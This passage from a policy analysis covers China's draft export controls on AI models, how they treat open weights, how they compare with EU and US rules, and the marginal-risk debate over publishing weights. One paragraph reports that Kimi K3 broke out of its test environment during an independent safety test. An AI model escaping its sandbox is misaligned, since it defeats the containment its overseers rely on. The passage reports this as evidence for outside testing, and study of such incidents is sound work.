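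No released Chinese model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 20 October, according to estimates cited by ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter about Chinese technology policy. The highest estimate was about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. But four models had more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. A developer could stay below a 2-trillion-parameter limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion, though this might reduce the model's performance. But Alibaba was planning models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

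The top-ten condition is much less precise. The draft lists overall performance, specialised skills, number of calls, safety and training efficiency, but doesn't specify whose rankings count. ChinaTalk points out that ranking organisations often disagree and that a high number of calls could bring in weaker models, so a cheap, widely used model might need a licence even if it scores poorly on difficult tests. Because officials would check the ranking at the time of export, a company could wait until newer models pushed its own out of the top ten. For models below the other two limits, the rule might then only delay export by a few months.

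### What would count as an export

The Ministry of Commerce explained the draft in a Q&A, reproduced in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The draft's main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table shows how this test would apply to one restricted model, depending on how the company offers it to foreigners.

| What the company does | Proposed treatment |
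|---|---|
| Offers the model through an API, app, website or other online software | Outside the controls on model exports |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls on model exports |
| Puts a copy on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run independently | An export that needs a licence |
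| Publishes the weights for the first time | An export that qualifies for easier procedures, such as an automatic licence |
| Continues to share weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

A Chinese company could therefore keep selling its model's answers to foreign customers without needing permission to export the model. This gives Chinese companies another reason to host their models and keep the weights private. They also have a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect, since technology that is already public would be exempt.

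Automatic licensing is supposed to keep the rules from discouraging open releases. The ministry said these exports could go ahead upon registration, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. Colville also thought the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies. Even if officials approve every application, they will know about each large release before it happens and can ask for changes.

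Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technology, so a company couldn't use this faster procedure to publish something on the banned list. The draft exempts any AI technology that is already public, but the treatment of a new open-weight model would depend largely on whether officials classed its general hacking ability as banned malicious-code technology or as something less serious.

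### Registration and what has happened since

One part of the plan took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including those already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list, and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license. The registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases.

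Companies must also register if control of Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner. After a security review, Chinese authorities had reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Under the new system, the government could apply export rules to such a sale as well, even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* identifies 玉渊谭天 as part of China's state broadcaster. These cases suggest that registration isn't an informal ban, but they don't show how officials will treat the largest models, since DeepSeek had none above 2 trillion parameters.

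The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) reported that the consultation had ended and defended the controls as routine. On 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal. Lawyers involved in the discussions told 玉渊谭天 that the government had adjusted earlier drafts after companies raised concerns, so the thresholds could change again.

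### What Chinese developers did

By mid-November, several of the largest Chinese developers had become more cautious. Alibaba introduced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson report that these companies' recent models are weaker at attacking computer systems but better at defending them.

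The companies had reasons besides the government's proposal, although the timing fits it. Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model, which suggests that it wants to earn more from its best work. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models would soon be good enough at hacking, and later at biology, to do real harm. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 two months before the draft appeared, so that decision at least can't have been a response to the draft.

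Reducing Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability doesn't seem to have weakened its general abilities much, since Raschka found it only 93 days behind the frontier. But nobody outside Moonshot can compare it with a version that kept its hacking ability. Outsiders also need to test how much of the reduction survives further training. If Moonshot mostly taught the model to refuse hacking requests, people who download it may be able to restore the ability with little further training.

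A US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, so Z.ai's review evidently didn't remove the model's hacking ability. The warnings could still help organisations fix the flaws Z.ai had found, but not the ones that users of GLM-5.3 would find later.

### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. It waives this requirement for open-source models if the developer publishes the weights and enough information about the architecture and use. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

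The waiver doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain good security, even if it publishes the weights. The largest Chinese models, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, are above the European threshold but well below the Chinese one. V4-Pro's pre-training is just under the European threshold, and post-training could push the total above it.

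Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use doesn't count as open source. A company that tightens its licence to make money may therefore have to produce more documentation. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall of published weights would work only on the developer and on companies that obey the law, and wouldn't remove copies from private computers.

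The United States has mostly encouraged open releases. The NTIA recommended monitoring rather than restrictions in 2024, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-source and open-weight models. Even the now-repealed AI Diffusion Rule, which covered some closed models' weights, exempted published ones. Under federal rules, an American company can therefore publish a model of Kimi K3's size without an export licence. If the draft becomes law, a Chinese company would need at least an automatic licence to do the same.

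California's SB 53 uses the same figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as China's draft. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't forbid them to publish weights. The federal government can still intervene in particular cases, as it did when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. A similar order could stop a company from publishing a model's weights. If the weights were already public, an order could do little more than stop the company from distributing them further.

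### Whether developers should publish weights

Supporters of open weights often begin by arguing that they help research. 玉渊谭天 argues that training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so many institutions could check models themselves. Renting enough chips to run Kimi K2.5 costs a few hundred dollars a day, which many university departments could afford. Researchers can also test a hosted model, but the provider may change it during the experiment, hide its reasoning or close their account.

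In an independent test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3 broke out of its test environment, though it didn't go on to attack other companies' websites. If researchers discover a fault like this after the weights are public, they can warn people, but the developer can't correct the copies already in use. Independent research is therefore at least as good a reason to give outsiders access before release as it is to release the weights.

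Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies and governments. Someone who runs a downloaded model can't lose access to it the way Claude Fable 5's users did in June 2026. China's draft wouldn't make the Indian companies Shivam discusses stop using the DeepSeek and Qwen models they have already downloaded, but it could delay or prevent their access to future ones. They still depend on China for improvements unless they can make their own.

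Security companies have a similar interest in local control. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and others joined Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026. The alliance argues that defenders need models they can inspect, customise and run on their own machines. For example, a company under attack might want a model to examine malicious code and stolen passwords. A hosted service could refuse to handle this material, and the company might not want to send it to anyone else. Nvidia also benefits because companies that run their own models buy chips.

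Attackers can use the same models. According to Ding and Anderson, CrowdStrike researchers said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This shows that attackers find an open-weight model useful enough for real operations. But the number of countries doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or whether the hackers would have managed without DeepSeek. DeepSeek offers a hosted service too, so to blame the open release, investigators would also have to establish that the hackers ran downloaded weights.

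Whether a public model helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on how quickly defenders can act. If a model finds a flaw in a popular program, the programmers may fix it in a day, but thousands of organisations then have to install the update, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't. A company that controls its own software and updates it automatically may gain more from a powerful public model than a hospital with old equipment.

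Publishing a model also gives its developer less leverage to make others act carefully. OpenAI got stronger protections from SpaceX after threatening to withdraw its models from Cursor. The threat would have been much weaker if SpaceX could have downloaded those models. Similarly, a government that wants to trade access to a powerful model for safety commitments has little to offer if the other side already has the weights.

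A supporter of open weights can reply that customers fear this power to refuse access, since a company can also use it to raise prices or weaken a competitor. Whether losing that power is good depends on how the company would have used it. Customers' independence may matter more for an ordinary coding model, but if a model could help someone cause mass casualties, the ability to refuse access probably matters more, even if the company sometimes abuses it.

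### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk that the release adds to what is already available. This can be small even when the model is dangerous, because attackers may already have something just as good. The NTIA based its 2024 assessment of open-weight models on marginal risk, comparing them with closed models and other technologies.

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version for biology and hacking and compared it with existing open-weight models. Its researchers concluded that this version might slightly increase what people could do in biology. It performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model. These results contributed to the decision to publish gpt-oss. A model with the same abilities would have added much more risk a year or two earlier, when the alternatives were weaker.

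Time matters because another developer may soon publish a similar model. A simple estimate of the harm caused by a release is

$$\text{marginal harm} = (h_1 - h_0) \times L$$

where *h*<sub>1</sub> is the monthly harm with the model available, *h*<sub>0</sub> is the monthly harm without it, and *L* is the number of months until someone else would publish an equally capable model. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a month with existing tools and would carry out 130 with the new model. If a similar model would appear four months later anyway, the release causes 120 additional attacks. If it would appear after one month, the release causes 30.

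For a company deciding whether to publish, *L* is the time until the next comparable open-weight model. This can be much shorter than the lag between closed and open models. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Based on that difference alone, if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, freely available models would be about three months further behind. The gap could then grow, because other open-weight developers also build on Chinese models and methods.

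The formula can also understate the value of a delay if defenders use the time to improve security. If they fix half of the flaws that the new model would have helped attackers exploit during the four months, a similar model might add 15 attacks a month instead of 30 when it arrives. That reduction would last beyond the four months, at least until attackers found new flaws.

People also disagree about whether to count closed models as already available to attackers. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. If attackers could easily use Claude for hacking despite its safeguards, GLM-5.2 gave them little new, but if the safeguards mostly worked, it gave them an ability that only legitimate users had been able to rely on. A good estimate of marginal risk therefore needs evidence about how often attackers get past a hosted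 model's safeguards, as well as the two models' scores.

A short lag creates a further problem if every company reasons the same way. Each can correctly say that a competitor will publish something similar in a few months, so its own release adds little. If they all publish for this reason, they bring about the releases they predicted. An agreement among the leading developers to wait could prevent much more harm than any one of them could by waiting alone, but it would have to include nearly every developer capable of building such a model.

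Small increases can also add up. Suppose each new open-weight model makes attackers 5% more effective than the last, and a regulator considers a 5% increase acceptable. After 12 releases, attackers would be about 80% more effective, even though the regulator had accepted each release. A regulator can catch this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, such as the start of the previous year.
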